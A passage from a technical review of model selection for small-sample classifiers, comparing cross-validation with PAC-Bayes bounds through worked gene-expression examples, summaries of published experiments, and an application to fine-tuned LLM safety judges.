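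*Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* shows that cross-validation finds the best model whenever every risk estimate is off by less than a certain fraction of the gap between the best model and the next best. With 50 examples, the standard deviation of each estimate is about 0.06, so a gap of 0.05 is too small.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the winner's optimism on real gene-expression data. They compared 124 classifiers, which combined ten methods with different numbers of genes, gene-selection rules and settings. They shuffled the labels of the 62 colon tissues, which removed any real signal but preserved the correlations between genes. The median error in five-fold cross-validation was 43% across the classifiers, but the best of the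 124 typically had an error of 31%, lower than the 35% from always guessing "tumour". On 102 prostate tissues the two figures were 52% and 41%.

With the true labels, the best classifier for the colon data had an error rate of 11%. Boulesteix and Strobl suggest reporting this figure next to the 31% from shuffled labels, so that readers can see how much of the apparent success could come from the search. They also repeated the comparison on random subsets with 60% to 95% of the colon tissues, and the lowest error rate stayed at about 12% to 13% at every subset size. Smaller samples made the individual classifiers worse, which raised the minimum, but also made their error estimates noisier, which lowered it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A low minimum error rate therefore doesn't show that the sample was large enough.

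### Overfitting the selection criterion

Searching for a low score can also lead to a worse classifier. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared two versions of a kernel classifier on 13 benchmark data sets, one with a single kernel width and the other with a separate width for every feature. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not do worse.

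Cawley and Talbot tuned both versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, using squared error. The version with many widths had a significantly lower test error on only one data set. On the heart-disease data, with 170 training examples and 13 features, it had a better average leave-one-out score than the version with one width (37.0 against 42.6) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). The extra widths gave the search more ways to fit the peculiarities of the sample.

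They also followed the search step by step on 1,000 simulated data sets with 64 examples each. The cross-validation error fell throughout, while the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then started to rise.

Bayesian model selection had the same problem. When Cawley and Talbot tuned a similar classifier by its approximate marginal likelihood, the version with many widths had the higher marginal likelihood on the heart data, but its test error was 19.8%, against 16.7% for the other version. They extend the warning to selection by performance bounds, though they did not test one.

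Cawley and Talbot's analysis nevertheless contains one of the better arguments for using a loose bound. A biased criterion whose minimum varies little between samples can select better models than an unbiased one whose minimum varies widely. This extends the constant-gap argument to noisy criteria. It favours a PAC-Bayes bound only if the bound's minimum is near the setting with the lowest true error. For very small data sets, Cawley and Talbot would rather average over the possible settings than choose one.

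### Genes chosen before the split

Researchers make a more serious error when they select genes using all the tissue samples and then cross-validate a classifier on only those genes. The gene selection has already used the held-out samples, so they no longer provide an independent test.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured selection bias on the colon and leukaemia data. They compared leave-one-out estimates for genes chosen using all the tissues with ten-fold estimates that repeated the gene selection inside every fold. With the real labels, they used Fisher's linear discriminant and added genes one at a time. They also shuffled the colon labels 20 times and trained a support vector machine, removing the least useful genes step by step.

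| Data | Genes chosen on all tissues | Genes chosen again in each fold |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon, shuffled labels | close to 0% | 40–45% |

The first two figures in the middle column are for only three genes, and the last is for 128. With shuffled labels there was nothing to learn, yet the faulty procedure estimated almost perfect accuracy, because the genes that matched the shuffled labels by chance also matched the labels of the held-out tissues.

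Repeating the gene selection in each fold removed nearly all of this bias. In a separate check on the colon data, ten-fold estimates made this way from half of the tissues were close to the error on the other half. Ambroise and McLachlan preferred ten folds to leave-one-out because the leave-one-out estimate varied more. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* cites nine publications that still made the mistake of not repeating the selection in each fold after their warning.

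A PAC-Bayes bound can go wrong in the same way. If researchers use the labels to pick 100 of 2,000 genes and then spread the prior over those 100, the theorem no longer applies. Shah and colleagues avoid this by spreading the prior over all the genes in the data set.

### Adding a bound to the cross-validation error

Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?* They asked whether a classifier's accuracy shows that two groups of people differ at all, a common question in brain imaging. They did not choose between models, despite the paper's title.

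The usual test shuffles the labels many times and checks whether the true labels give a higher cross-validated accuracy than nearly all the shuffled ones. Gorriz and colleagues instead add a penalty to the cross-validation error, and report a difference only if the total is below 0.5. The penalty comes from a PAC-Bayes bound that McAllester developed for dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of a model's weights. For λ > 1/2, the bound is

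R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + [ r(Q) + (2λ²/m)·(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)) ] / (2λ−1).

For a linear classifier with weights w and dropout rate α, the divergence is (1−α)‖w‖²/2, so a higher dropout rate reduces the penalty. In the opening example, which has 6 errors on 60 tissues and 5 nats of divergence, the lowest value of this bound over all λ is 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

The experiments tested linear support vector machines on simulated groups of 20 to 500 examples, mostly with one to six features, and on brain scans of 400 people. The scans came from four groups of 100 people: healthy people, people with Alzheimer's disease, people with mild cognitive impairment that progressed to Alzheimer's, and people whose impairment did not. Each person's measurements were reduced to at most 20 features.

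When the simulated groups did not differ, the usual test with ten-fold cross-validation reported a difference more often than the nominal 5% in several settings, and larger samples only partly corrected this. The test with the added penalty reported false differences less than 5% of the time but missed real ones in small samples. In the harder simulations, where each group was a mixture of two clusters, it needed about 200 examples to detect a difference of four standard deviations between the group centres, and about 300 for a difference of three.

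The false-positive results are useful evidence about the test, but the theory behind it is shaky. The theorem concerns the error on the training sample, but Gorriz and colleagues use the cross-validation error instead. They also take the lowest value over λ after seeing the data, which requires a correction, as Gorriz notes in the later paper. And they use the same number for the error threshold and for δ, and suggest 0.5, so even a valid theorem would allow the bound to fail half the time. The low false-positive rate is therefore a simulation result, not a guarantee. It is also weak evidence about how well the method ranks classifiers on thousands of genes, because a penalty large enough to prevent false alarms can still put the candidates in the wrong order.

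In the later paper, Gorriz makes a case for training on all the data. In small simulated samples made up of several subgroups, some folds contained too few examples of the rarer subgroups. Gorriz found that the training error plus a correction could then give a tighter valid bound than k-fold cross-validation, but this advantage disappeared in larger samples.

### Noise against pessimism

Suppose the 20 equal candidates are rules fixed in advance, with equal prior weights, and the best makes 7 errors on the 50 examples. Its cross-validation score of 14% underestimates its true error of 25%, while the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with δ = 0.05 overestimates it at 41%. Both methods pick the same winner, because the penalty of ln 20 is the same for every candidate. When the candidates are equally complex, choosing by the bound is therefore no more stable than choosing by error count.

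The bound is steadier only when complexity differs. On the colon data, a second gene had to remove about four errors from 50 tissues to lower the bound, so a lucky difference of one or two errors would not have changed the choice. To see what this costs, suppose a simple and a complex classifier disagree on 10 of 50 tissues on average. Cross-validation picks the one with fewer errors, and a coin toss settles ties. A rule modelled on the bound picks the complex classifier only if it makes at least four fewer errors. The table shows how often each method picks the complex classifier:

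| True error of the complex classifier | Fewer errors wins | Four-error lead required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 higher | 5% | under 1% |
| 0.05 higher | 22% | 3% |
| Equal | 50% | 13% |
| 0.05 lower | 78% | 37% |
| 0.10 lower | 95% | 68% |

This calculation uses errors on new tissues for both methods. A real bound uses training errors, which tend to fall as classifiers become more complex, so selecting by it would favour simple classifiers somewhat less than the table shows.

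When the true errors differ by 0.05, cross-validation picks the worse classifier 22% of the time, whether the simple or the complex one is better. The four-error rule does so 3% of the time if the simple classifier is better and 63% of the time if the complex one is. It makes fewer mistakes overall than cross-validation only if the complex classifier is better in less than about a third of such comparisons, or less than about a sixth when the true errors differ by 0.10.

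Noise in cross-validation scores does the most harm when researchers compare hundreds of settings, use an unstable algorithm, or report the best score as the chosen classifier's error rate. Nested cross-validation corrects the reported error but does not make the choice less noisy. The bound's pessimism is most harmful when the useful signal is spread over many genes, as it may be in the leukaemia data, because selecting by the bound then rules out the classifiers that could use that signal. For 60 tissues and a short list of quite different candidates, repeated cross-validation with gene selection inside every fold is a better guide than the bound. For a long list of settings with nearly equal scores, preferring simpler classifiers is a sensible precaution, but these results do not show that the bound sets the strength of that preference correctly.

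## Whether a better prior closes the gap

With 60 tissues, a PAC-Bayes bound depends heavily on how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The table shows the PAC-Bayes-kl bound for a classifier with an empirical risk of 0.10, at δ = 0.05.

| Divergence (nats) | Bound, 60 tissues | Bound, 600 tissues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

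Increasing the divergence from 0 to 20 nats adds 0.26 to the bound with 60 tissues, but only 0.06 with 600. In the opening example, the bound is informative only if it is below one third, the error rate of always guessing "tumour". To stay below that, the divergence can be at most 83 nats with 600 tissues but only 3.2 nats with 60, and identifying one gene out of 5,000 takes 8.5 nats.

A prior that favours good classifiers would reduce the divergence. Researchers have built such priors from part of the data, from a short list of candidates, and from models trained on other data.

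### Spending tissues on the prior

As in the 2006 experiment with support vector machines, the researchers can learn the prior P₁ on one part of the data, compute the bound on the remaining m₂ examples, and still train the final classifier on everything. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting inequality, which holds for m₂ ≥ 8:

kl(r₂(Q)||R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P₁) + ln(2√m₂/δ)) / m₂.

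Here r₂(Q) is the empirical risk on those m₂ examples.

The split lowers the divergence but also lowers the number it is divided by. The next table shows how small the new divergence must be for the split to improve the bound on 60 tissues, assuming the classifier's empirical risk stays the same.

| Tissues for the prior | Tissues in the bound | Old divergence 5 nats | Old divergence 11 nats | Old divergence 20 nats |
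|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| 30 | 30 | impossible | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 20 | impossible | 0.4 | 3.4 |

The one-gene colon classifier had a divergence of 11 nats. If half of the 60 tissues are used to learn the prior, that prior must reduce the divergence to 3.0 nats to avoid loosening the bound, which means narrowing the search to about 20 equally weighted rules. An even split cannot tighten the bound for a posterior that started with a divergence of 5 nats.

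An even split also rules out an informative bound at this error rate. With 3 errors on the 30 remaining tissues, the bound is 0.36 even if the posterior equals the learned prior. The 30 tissues are then a test set, and the binomial-tail bound on them is 0.24.

A better fixed prior cannot always replace the split. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) shows this using a bound that is linear in the divergence, for which the best fixed prior is the average of the posteriors that the learner would produce over all possible samples. Computing this "oracle" prior requires knowing the distribution of the data, but even this prior can give a looser bound than one that has seen some of the sample. For a random even split of 60 examples to tighten the bound at δ = 0.05, the average divergence must fall to at least 1.5 nats below half its value without the split.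 The corresponding figure for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound in the table is 2.5 nats.

They also built a case where the difference is large. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples in which most of the features are noise, and each example has less influence than the one before. The bound exceeds 1 with the best fixed prior, but is about 0.15 if the prior may depend on the first 24 examples.

The example depends on the learner's declining step size, as Dziugaite and colleagues point out. The t-th training example contributes to the weights with a factor of 1/t, so the first 24 account for about 98% of the variance that the noise adds to the weights. An SVM or a rule based on one gene does not depend on the order of the tissues, so a prior based on the first few would contain much less information about the final classifier. The prior in the example also uses knowledge of the true distribution,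 which no researcher has.

A prior may also draw on the whole sample if it satisfies differential privacy, a formal limit on the influence of any one example. Alquier describes this result, which is due to Dziugaite and Roy. The limit ε usually has to be much less than one, and *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) notes that this can be hard to achieve. It would be especially hard with 60 tissues, because each one carries a large share of the information.

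### How much data to give the prior

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) measured the trade-off on neural networks in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They used between 0% and 90% of the training data to learn the prior, on six data sets with 3,751 to 70,000 examples. Bioresponse, with 3,751 examples and 1,777 features, has the highest ratio of features to examples. The table shows the bound on the Gibbs classifier, followed by its test error.

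| Share for the prior | Bioresponse | Spambase | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.531 / 0.494 | 0.485 / 0.406 | 0.321 / 0.220 |
| 10% | 0.344 / 0.315 | 0.213 / 0.153 | 0.082 / 0.075 |
| 25% | 0.314 / 0.270 | 0.197 / 0.133 | 0.047 / 0.046 |
| 50% | 0.291 / 0.258 | 0.127 / 0.065 | 0.030 / 0.027 |
| 75% | 0.305 / 0.258 | 0.144 / 0.056 | 0.028 / 0.023 |
| 90% | 0.345 / 0.255 | 0.182 / 0.062 | 0.026 / 0.022 |

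Without a learned prior, the Bioresponse network did hardly better than chance, because the penalty kept the posterior close to a random starting point. Training the prior on a tenth of the data improved both the bound and the classifier. The best share depended on the size of the data set. The two smallest, Bioresponse and Spambase, had their lowest bounds when half the data went to the prior, while on MNIST, using 90% for the prior still left about 6,000 images for the bound.

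The share of data used to learn the prior that gave the lowest bound did not always give the best classifier. On Spambase the bound was lowest at 50%, but the network that used 75% made fewer test errors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also trained ordinary networks without any bound, and these were at least as accurate as the best PAC-Bayes network on all six data sets.

Network size hardly affected the bound once the prior was learned. On Bioresponse, the bound was 0.287 for a network with about 36,000 parameters and 0.283 for one with 2.9 million. This is encouraging for data with thousands of features, but as in the 2020 MNIST experiments, almost all the learning took place in fitting the prior. When half of the Bioresponse data was used to learn the prior, the posterior diverged from it by less than 0.1 nats, so the bound included almost no penalty for divergence.

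### Self-certified networks on fewer than 100 examples

Pérez-Ortiz and several of the same colleagues call a method "self-certified" if it uses all the available data both to train a classifier and to give it a tight guarantee. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* tested this approach on random subsets of four data sets, with as few as 92 examples for Spambase and 75 for Bioresponse. At these sizes, the PAC-Bayes bounds stayed below 0.2 for Spambase and 0.5 for Bioresponse, while the test-set bounds for ordinary networks were between 0.7 and 0.8. They conclude that self-certified learning has been achieved for small data sets.

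These are the smallest samples in any of the neural-network experiments, and they are close to the size of a gene-expression study. But the test-set bounds were at a severe disadvantage because the researchers held out only 10% of the data. For Spambase, that is about nine of the 92 examples, and even a network that makes no errors on them has a bound of 0.31. If the researchers had held out 46 examples, half the data, a network with no errors would have had a bound of 0.07. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound on the same 46 examples cannot fall below 0.13.

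The PAC-Bayes method also had an advantage because the researchers tried several splits of the data between prior and bound and kept the one with the lowest bound. A valid guarantee needs a union bound over those splits, which the paper does not mention. With four splits, the union bound would add 1.4 nats.

The paper's results disagree with those of Foong and colleagues, whose one-dimensional tasks favoured the test-set bound. The paper suggests that the training methods and the use of real data may explain the difference. The size of the test set is probably at least as important, since the best test-set bound in the one-dimensional tasks came from holding out 60% of the examples.

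A self-certified network leaves no data for measuring its accuracy, so the experiment could not show directly whether training on everything improved the classifier.

### Updating the prior in stages

Learning a prior on half of the data wastes some information. The final bound treats a prior learned from 30 tissues in the same way as one learned from 3,000, and the examples behind it no longer count towards the certainty of the result. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to keep using them. For a learned prior P₁ and a number γ between 0 and 1, they split the posterior's risk into two parts:

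R(Q) = [R(Q) − γ·R(P₁)] + γ·R(P₁).

The procedure with two stages works as follows:

- The researcher starts with a fixed prior P₀ and learns P₁ on the first part of the data.
- P₁ is a posterior relative to P₀, and a PAC-Bayes bound allows a posterior to depend on the data. The researcher can therefore bound R(P₁) using all m examples, at a cost of KL(P₁||P₀).
- The researcher learns Q and bounds the difference in square brackets on the second part, at a cost of KL(Q||P₁). If Q and P₁ tend to fail on the same examples, the difference varies little and is easier to estimate than R(Q) itself.
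- Adding γ times the first bound to the second gives a bound on R(Q).

The same step can bound R(P₁) in terms of an even earlier prior, and so on for any number of stages. Wu and colleagues tested up to eight stages on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, each with 60,000 training examples. With eight stages, the first used 469 images and the last used 30,000. They set γ to one half.

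| Method | Bound, MNIST | Test error | Bound, Fashion-MNIST | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 0.457 | 0.335 | 0.464 | 0.384 |
| Prior learned on half the data | 0.408 | 0.371 | 0.440 | 0.413 |
| The same, plus a reference classifier | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.342 | 0.285 |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 0.321 | 0.139 | 0.404 | 0.266 |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 0.203 | 0.109 | 0.293 | 0.213 |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 0.158 | 0.097 | 0.242 | 0.192 |

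The method in the third row also bounds a difference in risk, but compares Q with a single classifier trained on the first half. Eight recursive stages gave lower bounds and lower test errors than this method on both data sets. Two stages gave a more accurate network but a higher bound.

All of these networks performed poorly by the standards of MNIST. The 2021 study obtained a bound of 0.030 and a test error of 0.027 with a prior learned on half of the data, probably because it trained the prior in the ordinary way, without a complexity penalty. Recursion therefore improved on weak baselines, and the gains may be smaller when the prior is already good.

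Recursion does not help with 60 tissues, because each stage adds its own logarithmic terms. Suppose the researchers use two stages of 30 tissues, and P₁ and Q misclassify the same 10% of the tissues. Suppose also that the divergence is 5 nats in the first stage and zero in the second. With γ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the recursive bound is 0.50. The ordinary bound with a fixed prior and a divergence of 5 nats was 0.36.

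### A short list of weak classifiers

Limiting the number of candidates also limits the divergence. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over M classifiers, the divergence equals ln M minus the entropy of the posterior, which measures how widely the posterior spreads its weight. Entropy cannot be negative, so the divergence is at most ln M. For 60 classifiers that maximum is 4.1 nats, reached only if the posterior puts all its weight on one classifier.

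In *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016) built such a list from the data. They drew M random subsets of k examples each, trained a weak classifier on every subset, and measured its error on the remaining m−k examples. The subsets do not depend on the contents of the examples, so a uniform prior over them is valid. The bound has m−k in the denominator instead of m, which loosens it only slightly if k is small.

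They then chose the weights by minimising a new bound, the PAC-Bayes-λ bound. In its general form, with probability at least 1−δ, every posterior Q and every λ between 0 and 2 satisfy

R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/(1−λ/2) + (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (λ(1−λ/2)m).

For the weak classifiers, r(Q) is the average error on the unseen examples and m−k replaces m. The bound follows from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound by two simplifications, so it is looser. In the opening example, with 6 errors on 60 tissues and 5 nats, its lowest value is 0.54, compared with 0.36. Its advantage is that it is easy to minimise. For a fixed λ, the best posterior is

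Q(h) proportional to P(h)·e^(−λm·r(h)),

and for a fixed posterior, the best λ is

λ = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 2m·r(Q)/(KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ)))).

Thiemann and colleagues alternate between the two formulas until the bound stops falling. In general this could end in a local minimum, but they proved that there is only one minimum if few classifiers have an error moderately above the best, and they never found a second one in their experiments. They then compute the final guarantee for the resulting weights with the tighter PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

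The formula for the posterior also determines how errors are weighed against complexity. One error counts as much as λ nats, and the best λ is always below one. In the opening example it is 0.81, whereas under the PAC-Bayes-kl bound an error counted as much as about two nats. The lower weight on errors penalises complexity more heavily, but this does limited harm when the divergence cannot exceed ln M.

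Thiemann and colleagues compared the weighted vote with a single SVM on eight UCI data sets, with 150 to 2,000 training examples and 3 to 122 features. They chose the single SVM's penalty and kernel width by five-fold cross-validation. The weak classifiers were also SVMs, mostly trained on no more than n+1 examples, where n is the number of features. Each had a randomly chosen kernel width, so weighting the classifiers also meant selecting among widths. A fairly small number of weak SVMs matched or nearly matched the accuracy of the cross-validated one and took far less time to train. The researchers describe the bounds as exceptionally tight.

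This is good evidence that minimising a bound can replace cross-validation for one tuning task. Thiemann and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier PAC-Bayes bound tight enough to compete with cross-validation in balancing complexity against training error. The favourable SVM results of 2006 do not contradict their statement, because the margin bound performed about as well as cross-validation on only two of the four data sets.

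The two methods also measure error differently. The 2006 bound combined each SVM's errors on its own training data with a penalty for its weights. Thiemann and colleagues test each classifier only on examples it was not trained on, as cross-validation does. Their bound is then used only to set how much weight each classifier gets, not to predict how much a flexible classifier overfits.

Gene-expression data would be a much harder test. Ionosphere, the data set with the most features for its size, still had 200 training examples for 34 features. With 5,000 genes and 60 tissues, subsets of n+1 examples are impossible. With subsets of 10 tissues, 60 weak classifiers and an average error of 10% on the unseen tissues, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound would lie between 0.30 and 0.37, depending on how widely the posterior spreads its weight. But classifiers trained on 10 tissues will rarely be that accurate.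 Classifiers trained on 30 would be better, but at the same 10% error the bound would rise to between 0.36 and 0.47.

### Eighty bits on top of a pretrained model

A model trained earlier on other data can supply a much more informative prior. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply this idea to language models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They start with a model that can already do this, freeze its weights, and train a small adaptation to a new set of safety rules. The frozen model is part of the prior, so the bound penalises only the adaptation.

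The adaptation is measured by the length of the computer file needed to reconstruct it. The prior halves the weight of a description with each extra bit, so each bit adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the penalty. The shortest adaptations have one trainable number per layer. For Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, two bits per number and 16 bits for a shared scale factor make 80 bits in total. Earlier versions of the adaptation had a separate scale factor for every layer and needed 576 bits. Encoding the length of the description as well brings the penalty for the 80-bit version to 63 nats.

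Researchers can also use the same data to choose among K configurations, such as different numbers of trainable values or levels of precision. Recording the choice takes ⌈log₂K⌉ bits, which is the union bound's ln K converted to bits and rounded up. That is 4 bits for nine configurations and 10 bits for a thousand.

Lamb and colleagues tested five models on four data sets: Egida with 792 training examples, OpenAI Moderation with 1,344, Aegis with 28,984 and BeaverTails with 300,567. On Egida, the shortest adaptations had bounds of 0.36 to 0.40 and test errors of 14% to 20%. LoRA, the standard adaptation method, needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and its bound was 1.00 on every data set. Yet LoRA had the lower test error for all five models on all four data sets, so a researcher who used the bound to choose between the two kinds of adaptation would have chosen the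 less accurate one every time. They picked the LoRA settings by test error, which slightly favours LoRA, but the differences on the two smaller data sets were mostly between 3 and 9 percentage points.

They also compared the PAC-Bayes bounds with ordinary held-out bounds, setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. With very little held out, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter on every data set, by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. On these two data sets, the held-out bound became tighter once about 10% of the data was held out, and on Aegis once about 1% was. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other.

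Ten percent of Egida is 79 examples. If a model misclassifies a fifth of them, the Chernoff bound that Lamb and colleagues used is about 0.32, and the exact binomial tail bound would be slightly lower. So the pretrained prior saves the researcher from holding out about 80 examples. That helps when there are 792 examples in total, and would help much more if there were 100.

A final experiment compared two ways of choosing among nine short adaptations of the smaller Llama Guard model, which has 1 billion parameters. One picked the adaptation with the lowest PAC-Bayes bound, and the other picked the one with the lowest error on a held-out 10% of the data.

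| Data set | Training examples | Test error, chosen by bound | Test error, chosen by held-out data | Lowest test error of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.153 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.164 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.287 | 0.284 | 0.268 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.213 |

Selecting by the bound and selecting by held-out data worked about equally well on the three larger data sets. On Egida, selecting by the bound led to the simplest adaptation, which made seven more errors on the 196 test examples than the one chosen using held-out data. With so few test examples, the difference could be chance, but we would expect a difference in this direction if the penalty were too heavy for small samples.

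The same 80 bits would be far too many for 60 examples. With a complexity term of 63 nats, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound would be 0.68 even if the classifier made no training errors. At an empirical risk of 0.10, bringing the bound below one third would take about 470 examples.

### Prior knowledge about genes

The nearest equivalent for gene expression would be a classifier or a larger model trained on other patients. All 60 new tissues could then be used to compute the bound. A model from another hospital may fit the new patients badly, but this would only raise the bound, not invalidate it.

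The model would have to be very good, because an informative bound at 6 errors allows only 3.2 nats, which is enough to choose among 25 ready-made classifiers but not to train a new one. If one existing classifier already made only 6 errors, the researcher could treat all 60 tissues as a test set, and the binomial tail would give a bound of 0.19.

Biological knowledge can also help without a pretrained model. Suppose the researchers give half of the prior's weight to 100 genes with a known role in the disease and spread the rest over the other 4,900. Picking a known gene then adds 5.3 nats to the KL term instead of 8.5, and picking any other gene adds 9.2. For a rule that uses a known gene and makes 6 errors, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound falls from 0.41 to 0.36. Knowing from other samples which genes rise and fall together would also help. If the 5,000 genes formed 100 groups of near copies, one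 gene could represent each group, and picking one of these 100 would add 4.6 nats.

The knowledge used to build the prior must not come from the tissue samples used to compute the bound. Lamb and colleagues face the same condition and say they are not aware of their test data having been used to train the frozen models. The condition is harder to meet with well-known gene-expression data because researchers have studied the public colon and leukaemia samples for decades. A list of "known" cancer genes may therefore rest partly on the same labels that the bound is supposed to treat as new.

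A prior of this kind also changes which classifier is selected. It favours the known genes by 3.9 nats, and at this sample size two nats are equivalent to about one training error. A rule based on an unfamiliar gene would therefore have to make about two fewer errors on the 60 tissues than a rule based on a known gene to be selected. This is sensible if the list of known genes is reliable, but it would make a new marker harder to find.

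## Where the bound ranks models wrongly

If the prior favours well-known genes, the bound can be worse for a rule based on a lesser-known gene even when that rule is better. Even a valid bound ranks two candidates wrongly when the gap between bound and true risk for the better candidate exceeds the gap for the worse one by more than the difference in their true risks.

### A second gene that does not pay for itself

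Suppose the researchers with 60 tissues and 5,000 genes compare a one-gene rule with a conjunction of two genes. They use the prior of Shah and colleagues, and each threshold can move over 0.4 of its gene's range. The true risk is 0.20 for the one-gene rule and 0.13 for the conjunction. For simplicity, the training error rates equal the true risks, so the rules make 12 and 8 errors on the 60 tissues.

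| | True risk | KL divergence (nats) | Bound, 60 tissues | Bound, 600 tissues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gene | 0.20 | 12.0 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Two genes | 0.13 | 22.3 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The bound selects the worse, one-gene rule with 60 tissues and the better, two-gene rule with 600. At 60 tissues, the second gene removes four of the 12 errors, but it would have to remove six for the bound to select the two-gene rule. Shah and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the poor accuracy of their Occam's razor and sample-compression methods: with so few examples, the gain in accuracy from another feature does not offset the penalty for adding it.

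A good defence of the bound is that a useless gene can also remove four errors. Suppose the first gene misclassifies eight healthy tissues as tumours and four tumours as healthy, and classifies 44 tissues as tumours in all. A second gene removes four errors and adds none if, among those 44 tissues, the four with its lowest expression or the four with its highest are all healthy. For a gene unrelated to the disease, each of these outcomes has a probability of about 1 in 1,900. If the other 4,999 genes were all useless and independent, about five of them would still be expected to remove four errors, but the expected number that would remove six is only 0.04. The bound is therefore roughly as strict as a significance test at the 5% level, and researchers who see only the training errors cannot tell the useful gene from a lucky one.

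This defence weakens when many genes rise and fall together. Cross-validation also uses information that the bound does not. If it repeats the selection of the second gene in every fold, it tests whether the improvement carries over to other tissues, although the small sample makes that test noisy.

### Bounding one classifier and using another

PAC-Bayes bounds usually bound the error of the Gibbs classifier, while a hospital would use a single rule or a majority vote. Doubling the bound makes it valid for the majority vote but cannot correct a wrong ranking, because the candidates stay in the same order.

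The derivation of the factor of two uses only the average of the vote's margin, M. For each example, M is the weight under Q of the rules that are right minus the weight of those that are wrong. The vote is wrong only if M is zero or negative, and the average of M is 1 − 2R(Q).

The C-bound, which Alexandre Lacasse and colleagues introduced in 2006, also uses the spread of M. Let d be the disagreement, the probability that two rules drawn independently from Q give a new example different labels. The average of M² is 1 − 2d, and a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality gives

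risk of the vote ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R(Q))² / (1 − 2d), provided that R(Q) is below one half.

For the three rules that are each wrong on a different third of the examples, R(Q) is 1/3 and d is 4/9. The C-bound is then zero, which equals the majority vote's true error, while twice the Gibbs risk is 2/3.

The next table compares a single gene rule with equal-weight votes of five and fifteen rules whose errors are independent.

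| | Gibbs risk | Disagreement | True risk of the vote | Twice the Gibbs risk | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Five rules | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Fifteen rules | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Ranking by Gibbs risk selects the single rule, which is the least accurate of the three when used as a vote. The C-bound puts all three in the right order. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* states that the C-bound is at most twice the Gibbs risk if the Gibbs risk is no higher than the disagreement, and at least that much otherwise. A careful researcher might therefore take the smaller of the C-bound and twice the Gibbs risk as the limit for each candidate. That gives 0.40, 0.51 and 0.26, a worse ranking than the C-bound's because the single rule is again ahead of the five-rule vote, which is more accurate.

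*Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* tested how well these quantities follow the risk of real votes. It trained AdaBoost with decision stumps on half of each of several UCI data sets and measured the vote's error on the other half after every five rounds, up to 100. Neither the Gibbs risk nor the disagreement alone correlated clearly with that error, but the C-bound had an almost linear relation with it. The experiment computed the C-bound from labelled test examples, so it supports the C-bound as a description of a vote but does not show that 60 training tissues are enough to estimate it well. The paper also calls the C-bound computed on the training set "a great stopping criterion" for boosting, but used this way it includes no penalty for complexity and gives no guarantee.

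Turning the C-bound into a guarantee takes a lot of data. The simplest method bounds the Gibbs risk and the disagreement separately. If the Gibbs classifier errs on 30% of 60 tissues, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound on its risk is 0.52 even with zero divergence, which is too high for the C-bound because it requires a value below one half. Unlabelled tissues can help estimate the disagreement, which does not depend on labels, but not the Gibbs risk. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* also bounds the whole expression directly, which usually gives a tighter bound.

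*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* takes a different approach, which gives a guarantee for one fixed vote without the factor of two. Its posterior is a distribution over sets of voting weights. The researcher draws one set, uses it for every patient, and replaces the KL divergence in the bound with ln(Q/P) at the weights drawn. The guarantee holds with high probability over the sample and the single draw. A researcher who draws a hundred sets and keeps the one with the lowest bound needs a union bound over the hundred.

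The difference between the Gibbs classifier and the majority vote hardly matters for the gene conjunctions. On the six microarray data sets of Shah and colleagues, the Gibbs classifier averaged at most 0.9 more errors than the majority vote, because the genes are fixed and only the thresholds are random. The difference matters more for a vote over many weak genes.

### The same classifier in different units

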